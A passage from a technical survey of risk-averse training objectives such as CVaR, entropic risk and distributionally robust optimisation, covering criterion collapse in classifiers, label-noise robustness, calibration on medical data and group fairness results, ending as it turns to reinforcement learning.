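The method was tested on a simulated radio transmitter in Munich, which had to aim its beam at a user whose position was known only roughly. The loss was the share of data capacity that the transmitter failed to deliver. The target was a CVaR of at most 0.25 over the worst fifth of cases, with 95% confidence, using 12,000 calibration examples and 30 thresholds. The method met the target in all 500 trials, while a rival method built around value at risk missed it in 53.4% of them, though the rival was not designed to control CVaR. The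 trials redrew only the test data, so they don't check the 95% confidence level, which is a probability over calibration samples. The safety margin in the formula can be as large as 0.08 here, about a third of the target, and it would be four times as large for the worst twentieth of cases (α = 0.05).

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Both experiments in *Conformal Risk Training* guarantee it by splitting the data at random. In the battery experiment, the test days were scattered among the training days from 2011 to 2016, so the results don't show what would have happened in 2017. If prices become more volatile, the next day is no longer exchangeable with the earlier ones, and its CVaR can exceed the target by any amount up to the cap.

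*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows what a developer can still guarantee when the data drift or an opponent chooses them. Its method keeps adjusting the setting during use, after each decision.

1. Observe the loss L and compute λ + max(L − λ, 0)/α at the current threshold.
2. Make the setting more cautious if the result is above the target and bolder if it is below, in proportion to the difference.
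3. Move λ towards the value that would have been best for the losses so far.

For bounded losses, the CVaR of the T observed losses is at most the target plus C/√T, whatever the data were. The method requires observing the loss after every decision and having a fallback action with the lowest possible loss. The bound applies only to the T losses as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next decision. For losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.05, the constants that Chen and colleagues derive give a C of about 114, so guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.11 takes about a million decisions.

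## When the objective changes a trained classifier

Training on an OCE instead of the average loss does not always produce a different classifier. Whether it does depends on the loss function, how flexible the model is and how long training runs. Sometimes the two objectives provably lead to the same decisions, and only the model's confidence in them differs.

### Zero-one loss

Under zero-one loss, a classifier with error rate e has a loss of 1 on a fraction e of examples and 0 on the rest. At a threshold λ, the OCE's total is therefore

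$$\lambda+\phi(-\lambda)+e\,\bigl[\phi(1-\lambda)-\phi(-\lambda)\bigr].$$

Because φ is nondecreasing, the expression in brackets is never negative, so a lower error rate never gives a higher total. This holds at every λ, so it also holds for the lowest total over λ. A classifier with the lowest available error rate therefore minimises every OCE, and minimising the average zero-one loss already finds such a classifier.

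Holland proves this general result and calls the phenomenon "criterion collapse". Hu and colleagues had proved it in 2018 for DRO with divergence balls. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved it for CVaR, which has an especially simple form here:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min(e/\alpha,\;1).$$

At α = 0.2, classifiers with error rates of 8% and 12% have CVaRs of 0.4 and 0.6, the same order as under ERM. At α = 0.05, both have a CVaR of 1, because the worst 5% of examples are all mistakes. So when two classifiers have different error rates, CVaR either ranks them in the same order as the error rate or gives them the same value.

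The collapse also means that no OCE of zero-one loss can protect a neglected group. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of examples, its loss distribution is the same whether those mistakes all fall on one group or are spread evenly over the population.

The result does not apply to mean-variance with the full quadratic, because its transform decreases over part of its domain. But minimising this objective can favour a worse classifier. At c = 3, a classifier that is wrong half the time scores 1.25, and one that is always wrong scores 1. Holland finds the same kind of fault in an asymmetric version of the variance, whose minimum is at either the lowest or the highest available error rate.

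Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse by randomizing the classifier. In their example, five models are each right on 90% of examples, and at least four of them are right on every example. A system that picks one of the five at random for each case has an error probability of 0 or 0.2 on every example. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, while that of each model alone is 1. The average error rate is still 10%, so the system makes as many mistakes on average as a single model but spreads the risk over more examples. A majority vote of the five models would be right every time in this example.

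Their training method builds such a collection by boosting, which trains models one after another on changing weights.

1. Give all n training examples equal weight and train a model with low weighted error.
2. Find new weights, none above 1/(αn), on which every model trained up to this point does badly.
3. Train another model on these weights, and repeat.
4. Choose the probability of picking each model so that the collection's CVaR on the training data is as low as possible.

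The cap in the second step is the same one that defines CVaR's worst-case reweighting. On four benchmark datasets, the method had better tail performance than methods that train a single deterministic model. It needs models that still make mistakes on the training set, because a model with no training errors already has a training CVaR of zero, which boosting cannot reduce.

### Log loss and a fully flexible model

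Practitioners rarely train classifiers on zero-one loss, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They use a smoother substitute, usually log loss (cross-entropy). Log loss takes many values, so the argument above no longer applies, and different OCEs can rank models differently.

Holland proves a second collapse for classification with two labels and a model flexible enough to represent any function of the input. If the loss belongs to a broad family that includes log loss, and the transform φ is differentiable and *strictly* increasing, any model that minimises the OCE also has the lowest possible error rate. Entropic risk meets these conditions, but CVaR does not.

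To see why, consider inputs whose label is positive 90% of the time. A fully flexible model can report any probability p of a positive label for these inputs without affecting its predictions for others. At p = 50%, positive and negative examples have the same loss and so the same weight. Raising p slightly lowers the loss on each positive example as fast as it raises the loss on each negative one, but there are nine times as many positives. The best p is therefore above 50% for any strictly increasing φ, and the model predicts "positive", as it would under ERM.

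The reported probability does change. Under entropic risk, the model minimises the average of exp(γL), which for these inputs is

$$0.9\,p^{-\gamma}+0.1\,(1-p)^{-\gamma}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}.$$

With ERM, the case γ = 0, the model predicts the true 90%. With γ = 1 it predicts 75%, and with γ = 5, 59%. The same formula holds for inputs with any other share of positives, so the tilt divides all the log-odds by 1 + γ. This leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, and a developer could undo the change by multiplying the log-odds by 1 + γ. The model is less confident because a confident mistake has a very large log loss, and the exponential gives such losses most of the weight.

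CVaR has a stronger effect. Suppose that all inputs are of this kind and α = 0.1. When p is above 50%, the negative examples have the larger loss and make up the worst tenth, so the positive examples get zero weight and training pushes p down. When p is below 50%, the positives make up the worst tenth and training pushes p up. The model that minimizes CVaR therefore predicts exactly 50% on every input, and its labels depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. The same happens at any α up to 0.2, while at α = 0.5 the model predicts 80%. Holland's theorem requires a strictly increasing φ because a flat stretch, such as the one in the CVaR transform, allows such solutions.

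### When the model is limited

Without full flexibility, an OCE can select a classifier with a much higher error rate. Holland gives an example with inputs at three points on a plane. Ordinary examples at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) make up 90% of the data, and the other 10% are outliers at (2, −2).

Only two classifiers are available. Classifier 1 gives each input a score equal to its second coordinate minus its first, and predicts "positive" if the score is zero or more. Classifier 2 uses the negative of this score. Classifier 1 is right on all the ordinary examples and wrong on all the outliers, and Classifier 2 does the reverse. The log loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the absolute value of the score, negated if the prediction is wrong.

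| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on ordinary examples (90%) | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Log loss on outliers (10%) | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |
| Mean log loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 4.02 | 2.13 |

Training on CVaR at α = 0.1 selects Classifier 2, which is wrong 90% of the time, over Classifier 1. The same happens at any α below about 0.19, and under entropic risk with a tilt above about 1.1. Classifier 2 has the lower CVaR because its errors are moderate, while Classifier 1 is badly wrong on a few examples. A tail average of log loss measures how badly a model fails on its worst examples, so it is a poor measure of how many examples the model gets wrong.

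The example is extreme because the classifiers' confidence is fixed. If training could also multiply the score by any number, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be lowest when that number is zero. The model would then predict a probability of 50% for every example, with a loss of 0.69 on each. A real model can usually scale its scores, so a very small α is more likely to produce a classifier whose predicted probabilities are close to 50%.

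### Models that fit every training example

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit all of the examples exactly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, argue that for such models the weights have little effect on the final model. Their theory covers every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including methods whose weights change from step to step, such as training on an OCE, where the weights are φ'(L − λ).

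The argument starts from a linear model with squared error. The gradient of the loss on one example is the prediction error times the example's feature vector, so each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training example's feature vector to the parameters. The example weights change the size of these multiples, but the total change is always a linear combination of the same vectors. If no training example's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such total change fits all the data.

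Suppose two training examples have features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both have a target of 1. The parameters (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each fit both examples perfectly. But gradient descent from zero can reach only linear combinations of the two feature vectors, and the one that fits is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Giving the first example ten times the weight of the second changes the path to this point but not where the path ends.

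Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. They trained a linear model three times, once with ERM, once with equal total weight for the two digits, and once with Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the higher loss. All three runs converged to the same parameters.

The theory for neural networks relies on extremely wide networks behaving almost like linear models during training. With squared error, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network converge as the width grows. This theorem assumes that each example's weight settles at a positive value. Entropic risk fits the assumption well because all its weights approach 1 as the losses approach zero. CVaR fits it less well because it can give an example zero weight. The result for linear models requires only that the training error reach zero.

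Log loss never reaches zero, so classification needs a separate argument. Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a linear classifier trained with fixed weights on its examples converges to the same boundary as ERM, the one with the widest margin between the classes. They also cite two comparisons on real applications with distribution shift, in which reweighting methods and DRO mostly failed to beat ERM.

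None of this applies to a model that cannot fit its training data, either because the model is too small or because identical inputs have different labels. Some of its losses stay above zero, and the weights still determine which ones.

### Stopping early, regularising and using group labels

The weights also matter before training finishes. Zhai and colleagues cite tests by Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced Group DRO. In those tests, the performance of such methods dropped to ERM's level only after many passes over the data. A developer with a way to tell when to stop can therefore stop earlier and keep some of the benefit.

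Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, can prevent the model from fitting all the training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty too weak to worsen the training fit much also leaves the model close to the one ERM produces. To get a different model, the developer must therefore accept a clearly worse fit to the training data.

The theorem covers Group DRO, which uses group labels, so the labels alone do not avoid its conclusion. They help because a developer can use them to measure the worst group's error rate on held-out data, and then choose the penalty and the stopping point by that rate. Without labels, the obvious substitute is the CVaR of held-out mistakes, but it depends only on the overall error rate and so gives no extra information about the groups. The CVaR of held-out log loss does give extra information, although it partly measures the model's confidence.

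### Tests on image classifiers

Results from 2020 and 2024 are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared ERM with two alternatives, each computed on batches of 100 images: the CVaR of the batch, with α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the batch mean plus 0.5 or 1 times the standard deviation, which their variance-based bounds had suggested. They averaged the results over ten runs of 100 epochs (passes over the training data) each.

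Lee and colleagues measured the CVaR of log loss on test images, which the CVaR runs were supposed to reduce. After about 40 epochs, the networks trained on CVaR did worse on this measure than the ERM networks. At their best epochs, the networks trained with the standard deviation did about as well as the CVaR networks or better, and their results were much steadier across epochs. Lee and colleagues suspect overtraining and note that Curi and colleagues had also seen batch CVaR lose to ERM in some settings. The reweighting theory predicts that CVaR's advantage will fade but does not explain why CVaR would fall behind ERM. One possible reason is that the batch objective discards most of each batch.

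Holland trained networks from scratch on each of four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN) for 250 epochs, with log loss and several objectives, including CVaR, a chi-square form of DRO and entropic risk. Each objective had ten candidate settings, and for CVaR, chi-square DRO and entropic risk, one of the ten was equivalent to ERM. He kept the setting with the highest validation accuracy and repeated the process five times.

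For entropic risk, the best tilt was zero in every trial on every dataset. For DRO, the ERM setting was best in every trial on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST. CVaR kept some emphasis on the tail, with an average α of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, 0.72 on CIFAR-100, 0.54 on FashionMNIST and 0.80 on SVHN. Yet test accuracy was essentially the same for all the methods, and all of them could reach nearly perfect accuracy on the training data.

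These results are good evidence that a positive tilt does not raise average accuracy on balanced image datasets, but weak evidence about its effect on the tail. Holland chose the settings by overall accuracy, and reported only accuracy, mean log loss and the size of the parameters. A tilt that helped the hardest images but did slightly worse on the rest would not have been selected, so its benefit would not have appeared in the results.

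Two of the other objectives, which hold the training loss near a chosen level above zero, did noticeably better on mean test log loss. The simpler one, called Flooding, reverses the gradient steps whenever the mean loss falls below that level. Neither objective is an OCE, because both can penalise a loss for being too low.

### Rare classes and known groups

The clearest gains come from experiments that apply the tilt to groups. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) average the losses within each group, then take the entropic risk of those averages, weighted by group size. This requires group labels, but in classification the classes can serve as the groups.

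For models such as linear and logistic regression, increasing the tilt provably never raises the largest training loss or the variance of the training losses, and never lowers the mean training loss. So the question for any application is how much the mean has to rise.

The main test of class imbalance used HIV-1, a dataset in which one class is about a quarter as common as the other. Examples of the rare class were also removed until the ratio was 1:20.

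| Method | Rare class, 1:4 | Overall, 1:4 | Rare class, 1:20 | Overall, 1:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2% | 93.4% | 50.3% | 88.8% |
| Chi-square DRO | 84.4% | 93.9% | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Focal loss | 83.4% | 93.7% | 80.6% | 91.8% |
| Tilt over classes | 84.0% | 93.7% | 83.6% | 92.1% |

At 1:4, the differences are about as large as the standard errors. At 1:20, the tilt over classes raises accuracy on the rare class by 33 percentage points. Focal loss, an older method that reduces the weight of examples the model already classifies confidently, does nearly as well. The tilted method in the last row can also apply a negative tilt to individual examples to limit the effect of wrong labels. A variant without that feature scored almost the same, with 83.4% accuracy on the rare class and 91.8% overall.

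Overall accuracy probably rises too because the test set kept roughly the original 1:4 mix, so the rare class is more common in the test set than in training, which is the kind of shift that an OCE guards against. If the test set did keep that mix, accuracy on the common class fell from about 99% to about 94%. On new data with the training set's 1:20 mix, the tilt would lower overall accuracy, as expected, from about 97% with ERM to about 94%.

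A much simpler remedy for imbalance is to keep the ERM model and change the probability threshold at which it predicts the rare class. On the 1:4 data, a tilt of 50 gave 91.7% accuracy on the rare class and 92.4% overall. Lowering the ERM model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.26 gave 91.6% on the rare class and 91.7% overall. The lower threshold therefore achieved most of the improvement on the rare class without retraining, while the tilt's overall accuracy was 0.7 points higher.

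Li and colleagues also trained networks to tell handwritten fours from nines when one digit was far rarer than the other. A tilt of 100 matched or beat the final accuracy of specialised methods. It did not require the additional balanced dataset from which one of these methods learns the weights of its training examples, or that method's three gradient calculations per step.

Their test of fairness between groups used principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping only a few combinations of its features. The data were records of credit customers, divided into people with more and less education. Each group's loss was how much less accurate the shared compression was for that group than one fitted to it alone. Ordinary compression gave one group a smaller loss. A tilt of 10 reduced the gap, and a tilt of 200 made the two losses almost equal but raised the loss of the group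 that had been better off.

Tilting over devices gave a similar result in a vehicle-recognition task where 23 sensors each kept their own data. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 85.3% over all the sensors but 42.1% on the worst tenth. A tilt of only 0.1 raised accuracy on the worst tenth to 70.7% and left the average at 85.3%. An earlier method designed for this problem did equally well. The improvement is too large to dismiss, even though the worst tenth is only two or three sensors.

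In the class, education and sensor experiments, the program had each example's group label, so the results support tilting over known groups. They do not test the harder claim that an OCE of individual losses finds and helps a neglected group that nobody has labelled.

### Medical data and calibration

*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) applied OCEs to individual losses on two small medical datasets. It trained the same network, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, for 500 epochs on each objective. It measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at that level of confidence.

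| Objective | Heart disease: accuracy | Heart disease: calibration error | Breast cancer: accuracy | Breast cancer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log loss | 85.6% | 0.098 | 95.3% | 0.044 |
| Entropic risk | 85.6% | 0.109 | 95.9% | 0.021 |
| Monotone mean-variance | 86.7% | 0.119 | 96.5% | 0.026 |
| CVaR | 87.8% | 0.372 | 97.7% | 0.336 |
| Smooth-CVaR | 85.6% | 0.124 | 98.8% | 0.024 |

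The paper concludes that OCE models reach higher accuracy on the heart-disease data. The percentages match a test set of 90 patients, so the model trained with CVaR appears to have made 79 correct diagnoses instead of 77. A different random split of the data could easily reverse that difference.

The breast-cancer percentages match a test set of 171 cases, of which the ordinary network got 163 right and the Smooth-CVaR network 169. But plain logistic regression also got 169 right. If the program used the faulty Smooth-CVaR formula as printed, it was in effect minimising the mean loss, and the six-case difference would reflect variation between two runs of nearly the same method.

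The increase in calibration error under CVaR is far too large to be chance, and it appears in both datasets. The analysis of a flexible model also predicts it. With two classes, a model's confidence in its chosen label is at least 50%. A model with 87.8% accuracy that always reported 50% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.378, barely more than the CVaR network's 0.372. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.122, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. So the CVaR network was probably reporting close to 50% for nearly every heart patient.

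The CVaR network ranked patients about as well as the ordinary one. The chance that a randomly chosen patient with heart disease got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it was 94.4% for the CVaR network and 94.2% for the ordinary one. A doctor could use either network to decide whom to examine first, but would have to recalibrate the CVaR network's output on other data before using it to judge whether a patient's risk was 55% or 95%.

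Lower confidence can also improve calibration. On the breast-cancer data, the networks trained with entropic risk and monotone mean-variance had about half the calibration error of the ordinary network. A network trained for 500 epochs on a few hundred cases tends to become overconfident, and a moderate tilt may have offset some of that overconfidence.

The same explanation fits the paper's experiment on uncertainty estimation. The network predicts a number and a variance, which estimates how far off the prediction may be. The loss is the negative log density of the true value under the resulting normal distribution. On one simple regression dataset, replacing the mean of this loss with its entropic risk reduced the average calibration error from 0.072 to 0.029. An ensemble of several networks, a common remedy that takes more computation, had an error of 0.077.

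If the noise really is normal with variance τ² and the model is fully flexible, entropic risk does not lead to the correct variance. For an estimated variance v above γτ², the average of exp(γL) is proportional to

$$v^{\gamma/2}\left(1-\frac{\gamma\tau^2}{v}\right)^{-1/2},$$

which is smallest at v = (1 + γ)τ². This is the same factor by which the tilt divides the log-odds of a classifier. With γ = 1, the network would report twice the true variance, and an interval meant to contain 95% of outcomes would contain about 99.4%. An ordinary network with enough data would report the true variance. The improvement in the experiment therefore suggests that the ordinary network's variances were too small, and that the tilt happened to enlarge them by a suitable amount.

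## Outliers, wrong labels and the risk-seeking version

A large loss can mean that an example is rare and difficult, or that its label is wrong. An OCE depends only on the distribution of losses, so it weights both kinds of example the same way. If Model A's loss of 4.2 falls on scans of rare tumours, the developer wants those scans to have several times the ordinary weight. But if it falls on mislabelled scans, the same weight pushes the model to reproduce the errors.

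The problem gets worse as the model improves, because a model that does well on every correctly labeled example still has large losses on the mislabeled ones. Suppose 1% of examples are mislabeled and have the largest losses. They get 1% of the weight under ERM, 20% under CVaR at α = 0.05, and all of it at α = 0.01.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. On its 5,049 training records, CVaR and chi-square DRO gave lower and much less stable test accuracy than ERM. They then removed the 200 records with the largest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000, after which both tail objectives did well. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels again greatly reduced their accuracy but barely affected ERM.

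The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the removed COMPAS records. ERM is right on only 69% of COMPAS test cases, so many of the 1,000 removed records were probably accurate but hard to predict.

### The influence of one bad example

Statisticians measure sensitivity to bad data with the *influence function*. Mix a small share ε of examples with loss x into the data, and divide the resulting change in the objective by ε. The influence of x is the limit of this ratio as ε goes to zero. For an OCE with a single best threshold, the movement of λ* drops out, as it did in the gradient, and the influence is

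$$\lambda^*+\phi(x-\lambda^*)-\mathrm{OCE}_\phi(L).$$

The shape of φ therefore determines how fast the influence grows. For Model A the values are as follows.

| Added loss x | 0.2 | 4.2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | −0.4 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 19.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −2.0 | 18 | 47 | 97 |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.5 | −1.0 | 9.4 | 53 | 207 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | −0.8 | 7.6 | 2,835 | 62 million |

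An example's influence on expected loss grows linearly with its loss, with slope 1. Its influence on CVaR is linear above the threshold, with slope 1/α, here 5, and its influence on entropic risk grows exponentially. At a loss of 4.2, CVaR is more sensitive than entropic risk. A log loss of 20 means that the model gave the recorded label a probability of about two in a billion, which a very confident network can do when the label is wrong.

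These figures describe the effect of an infinitesimal amount of bad data and overstate what a larger amount does to entropic risk. If 1% of examples have a loss of 20, Model A's entropic risk rises from 2.05 to 15.4, not by the 620,000 that scaling up these figures would give, because the logarithm limits the increase. But that 1% then has practically all the weight in the gradient, compared with 5% under CVaR at α = 0.2.

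### Averaging the smallest losses

One response to unreliable labels is the inverted OCE, which Lee and colleagues define as

$$\overline{\mathrm{OCE}}_\phi(L)=\sup_\lambda\,\bigl\{\lambda-\mathbb{E}[\phi(\lambda-L)]\bigr\}=-\mathrm{OCE}_\phi(-L).$$

Negating the losses ranks the best examples as the worst, and the outer minus sign puts the result back on the original loss scale. For nonnegative losses and a nondecreasing φ, the result lies between zero and the mean loss.

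With the CVaR transform and α = k/n, the inverted OCE of n losses is the average of the k smallest. The k-th smallest loss is an optimal threshold λ. Raising λ above it increases the first term, but the subtracted second term grows by at least as much because at least k losses lie at or below λ. Lowering λ reduces the first term by at least as much as it reduces the second. Substituting the k-th smallest loss for λ gives the average of the k smallest losses.

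This is the objective behind co-teaching, a method for noisy labels by Han and colleagues. Two networks train side by side, and each selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest for the other to train on. The method doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong, but it also discards correct examples that are hard. Inverted CVaR at α = 0.8 ignores Model A's hard examples and gives it a value of 0.2, so it ranks Model A ahead of Model B, which has a value of 0.7.

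Inversion limits the influence of large losses. Under inverted CVaR, a loss of 20 has the same influence as any other loss above the threshold. For the inverted entropic risk, the influence is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(1-\frac{e^{-\gamma x}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\gamma L}]}\right),$$

which never exceeds 1/γ. On Model A with γ = 1, it is 0.98 for a loss of 4.2 and 1.00 for a loss of 20.

Lee and colleagues also give an upper bound for inverted mean-variance, but the influence has no lower bound, so adding an example with a large enough loss can reduce the objective by any amount. With c = 0.5, Model A scores 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, which is below its smallest loss. Its hard examples get a weight of −2.6, so training would increase their losses. The cause is again the decreasing part of the full quadratic, and the monotone version gives Model A a score of 0.26.

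The inverted OCE also loses convexity. Suppose a model must predict a single number for ten measurements, six equal to 0 and four equal to 10, and the objective is the average of the six smallest squared errors. Predicting 0 gives an objective of 0, the lowest possible value. Gradient descent starting from 10 stops at a local minimum at about 6.7, where the objective is about 22. Starting from 4, the ERM solution, it reaches 0.

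The bound that Lee and colleagues prove for the average loss has a related weakness. It contains a term proportional to the standard deviation of the trained model's training losses. A developer can compute this term, but it is large for a model that correctly avoids fitting the wrong labels, so the bound is loose in the case that motivates the method.

### Why a negative tilt needs a maximum

The inverted entropic risk is the tilted loss with a negative tilt, −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γL)]. The ordinary OCE formula cannot produce it, because a negative tilt makes the exponential transform concave. For Model A with a tilt of −1, the total at threshold λ is

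$$\lambda+1-0.738\,e^{\lambda}.$$

This is 0.30 at λ = 0.30, −104 at λ = 5 and about −16,000 at λ = 10. The average slope still equals 1 at λ = 0.30, but that point is now the maximum, so taking the supremum instead of the infimum gives the correct value, 0.30. A program that learns λ along with the model must therefore maximize over λ while minimizing over the model's parameters.

Li and colleagues deal with the loss of convexity by starting from a tilt of zero, which gives the ERM solution, and gradually lowering it. In one test they randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels and used a tilt of −2 throughout.

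| Labels randomised | ERM | Tilt of −2 | ERM on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| 40% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 28.4% | 45.5% | 79.2% |

The best specialised method did slightly better at 20% noise and slightly worse at the higher levels. The last column, which requires knowing which labels are wrong, shows how much room for improvement remains at 80% noise.

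Knowing who supplied each label helps far more. In a simulation with 100 annotators, 80 of whom labelled at random, Li and colleagues applied the negative tilt to each annotator's average loss instead of to the loss on each example. Accuracy reached 82.5%, the same as training only on the 20 reliable annotators' labels.

Random errors are easier to handle than consistent ones because they don't share a pattern. When Li and colleagues gave 40% or 80% of the points in a synthetic regression a consistent pattern of their own, the model trained with negative tilt fitted that pattern and had a high error on the clean data. The developer also has to choose the tilt. Aminian and colleagues prove bounds for negative tilt when the training data contain outliers, and use these bounds to choose the tilt in regression problems.

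### Discarding suspected errors before measuring the tail

A negative tilt limits the influence of outliers but no longer protects rare groups, so several methods are designed to do both. Zhai and colleagues propose DORO, which removes likely errors first. Each training step works as follows.

1. Compute the losses on a batch and drop the largest fraction ε of them.
2. Find the best threshold for the remaining losses.
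3. Take a gradient step on their CVaR, or on their chi-square DRO objective.

The ranking of Models A and B depends on ε, the fraction of examples dropped. For Model A at α = 0.2, dropping 5% of examples lowers the CVaR from 2.2 to 1.25. Dropping 10% removes every hard example and lowers the CVaR to 0.2. At any ε above about 0.077, Model A has a lower objective value than Model B, as it does under ERM.

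Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of faces, labelled by hair colour) and on CivilComments (online comments, labelled as toxic or not). The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group.

| | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO's gain over CVaR on CelebA is larger than the uncertainty between runs, while on CivilComments the confidence intervals overlap. DORO also made training steadier on CelebA, where the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points with CVaR to 4.0. The paper's claim that DORO always improves both average and worst-group accuracy is slightly overstated, since applying it to chi-square DRO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 83.9% to 82.2%.

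These results depend on group labels, because Zhai and colleagues chose α, ε and the epoch by worst-group accuracy, though they did not use the labels in training. Picking the model with the lowest CVaR or DORO objective on validation data instead gave unsatisfactory results. The best α on CelebA was about 0.25, although the smallest group makes up only 0.8% of the data, so a developer could not have set α from the group's size.

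If the clean losses have a mean square of at most σ², the trained model's CVaR can exceed the best possible by an amount of order σ√ε even with unlimited data, and no method can improve on this in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that making assumptions about the losses rather than the data leads to worse rates than robust statistics already achieves in regression. It also points out that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean. The filter relies on the current model's losses, so it misses wrong labels that the model has already memorised.

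*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a method that is averse to uncertainty about the distribution but does not optimise for the worst case. That aversion is enough to make the method overemphasise outliers.

### Tilting within groups and between them

Group labels in the training data allow a more selective approach. Li and colleagues compute the tilted loss of each group with an inner tilt τ, then combine the groups with an outer tilt t:

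$$\frac{1}{t}\log\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,e^{tR_g},\qquad R_g=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}e^{\tau L_i}\right),$$

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. A negative τ reduces the weight of examples that fit much worse than the rest of their group. A positive t increases the weight of groups that do badly as a whole.

In this example, a common class has 90 correctly labelled examples with a loss of 0.2 each and four mislabelled examples with a loss of 6 each. A rare class has five correctly labelled examples with a loss of 2 each and one mislabelled example with a loss of 6. The table shows each group's share of the gradient weight.

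| Objective | Common, correct | Rare, correct | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Single tilt of 1 | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| Single tilt of −2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Inner tilt −2, outer tilt 1 | 71% | 29% | under 0.01% |

No single tilt can produce the last row, because the wrong labels have larger losses than the rare class.

The main test used the HIV-1 data with a 1:20 class ratio and 30% of the labels reshuffled. Accuracy on the rare class was 24.0% with ERM and 25.2% with CVaR. Chi-square DRO got 5.1%, down from 62.2% on clean labels. An inner tilt of −2 with an outer tilt of 50 got 77.8%, and raised overall accuracy from 83.1% to 90.0%. A more complicated method designed for this combination of problems got 80.0% on the rare class and 86.7% overall.

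This test groups examples by their recorded labels, some of which are wrong. Reshuffling keeps the number of rare labels the same, so about 71% of the examples labelled rare really were rare, and the inner tilt could favour that majority. If 30% of the labels had been flipped instead, only about a tenth of the examples labelled rare would really have been rare, and the inner tilt would probably have discarded the correctly labelled ones. A harder test on CIFAR-10 swapped 40% of the labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and made those classes rare. Two-level tilting raised accuracy on those classes from 52.9% to 58.5% but lowered it on the clean classes from 94.4% to 91.3%.

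### Penalising deviation in both directions

Holland's threshold risks need no groups. They replace the rising transform with a function ρ that is zero at the threshold and increases on both sides:

$$\eta\lambda+\mathbb{E}\left[\rho\left(\frac{L-\lambda}{s}\right)\right].$$

The scale s sets what counts as a large deviation, η weights the threshold, and a shape parameter controls how fast ρ grows, from quadratically to not at all beyond a certain level. One intermediate shape is ρ(x) = log(1 + x²/2). With the threshold λ = 1 and s = 1, examples with losses of 2, 4.2 and 20 get weights of 0.67, 0.52 and 0.10, so moderately hard examples count most. An example with a loss of 0.2 gets a weight of −0.61, so training makes the model less confident on it.

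Shapes that grow this slowly have no best threshold λ when η is not zero, because the total falls without limit as λ moves away from the losses. The developer therefore has to fix λ in advance. Holland did this in a regression with squared error as the base loss, setting both λ and s to the median loss at the start of training. The data were a well-known record of Belgian phone calls that contains extreme values.

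CVaR and chi-square DRO gave lines at least as sensitive to the extreme values as ordinary least squares. Tilted losses could give a line that ignored those values, but the line jumped between two extremes, even though Holland tried 20 tilts between −0.025 and 0.025. Changing the shape of ρ moved the line gradually from ignoring the extreme values to following them closely. The median rule left gradient descent stuck from some starting points. Which line is right depends on whether the extreme values are recording errors or real surges in calls, and this can't be determined from the losses.

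## Sequential decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that may depend on the action. In classification, by contrast, the prediction on one example doesn't affect which example comes next. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sum of the rewards in one run is the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return, but a policy with a high average return can still have rare disastrous runs, just as a classifier with a low mean loss can still make rare errors.

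Rewards are gains, so the OCE takes its utility form,

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(Z)=\max_b\,\bigl\{b+\mathbb{E}[u(Z-b)]\bigr\},$$

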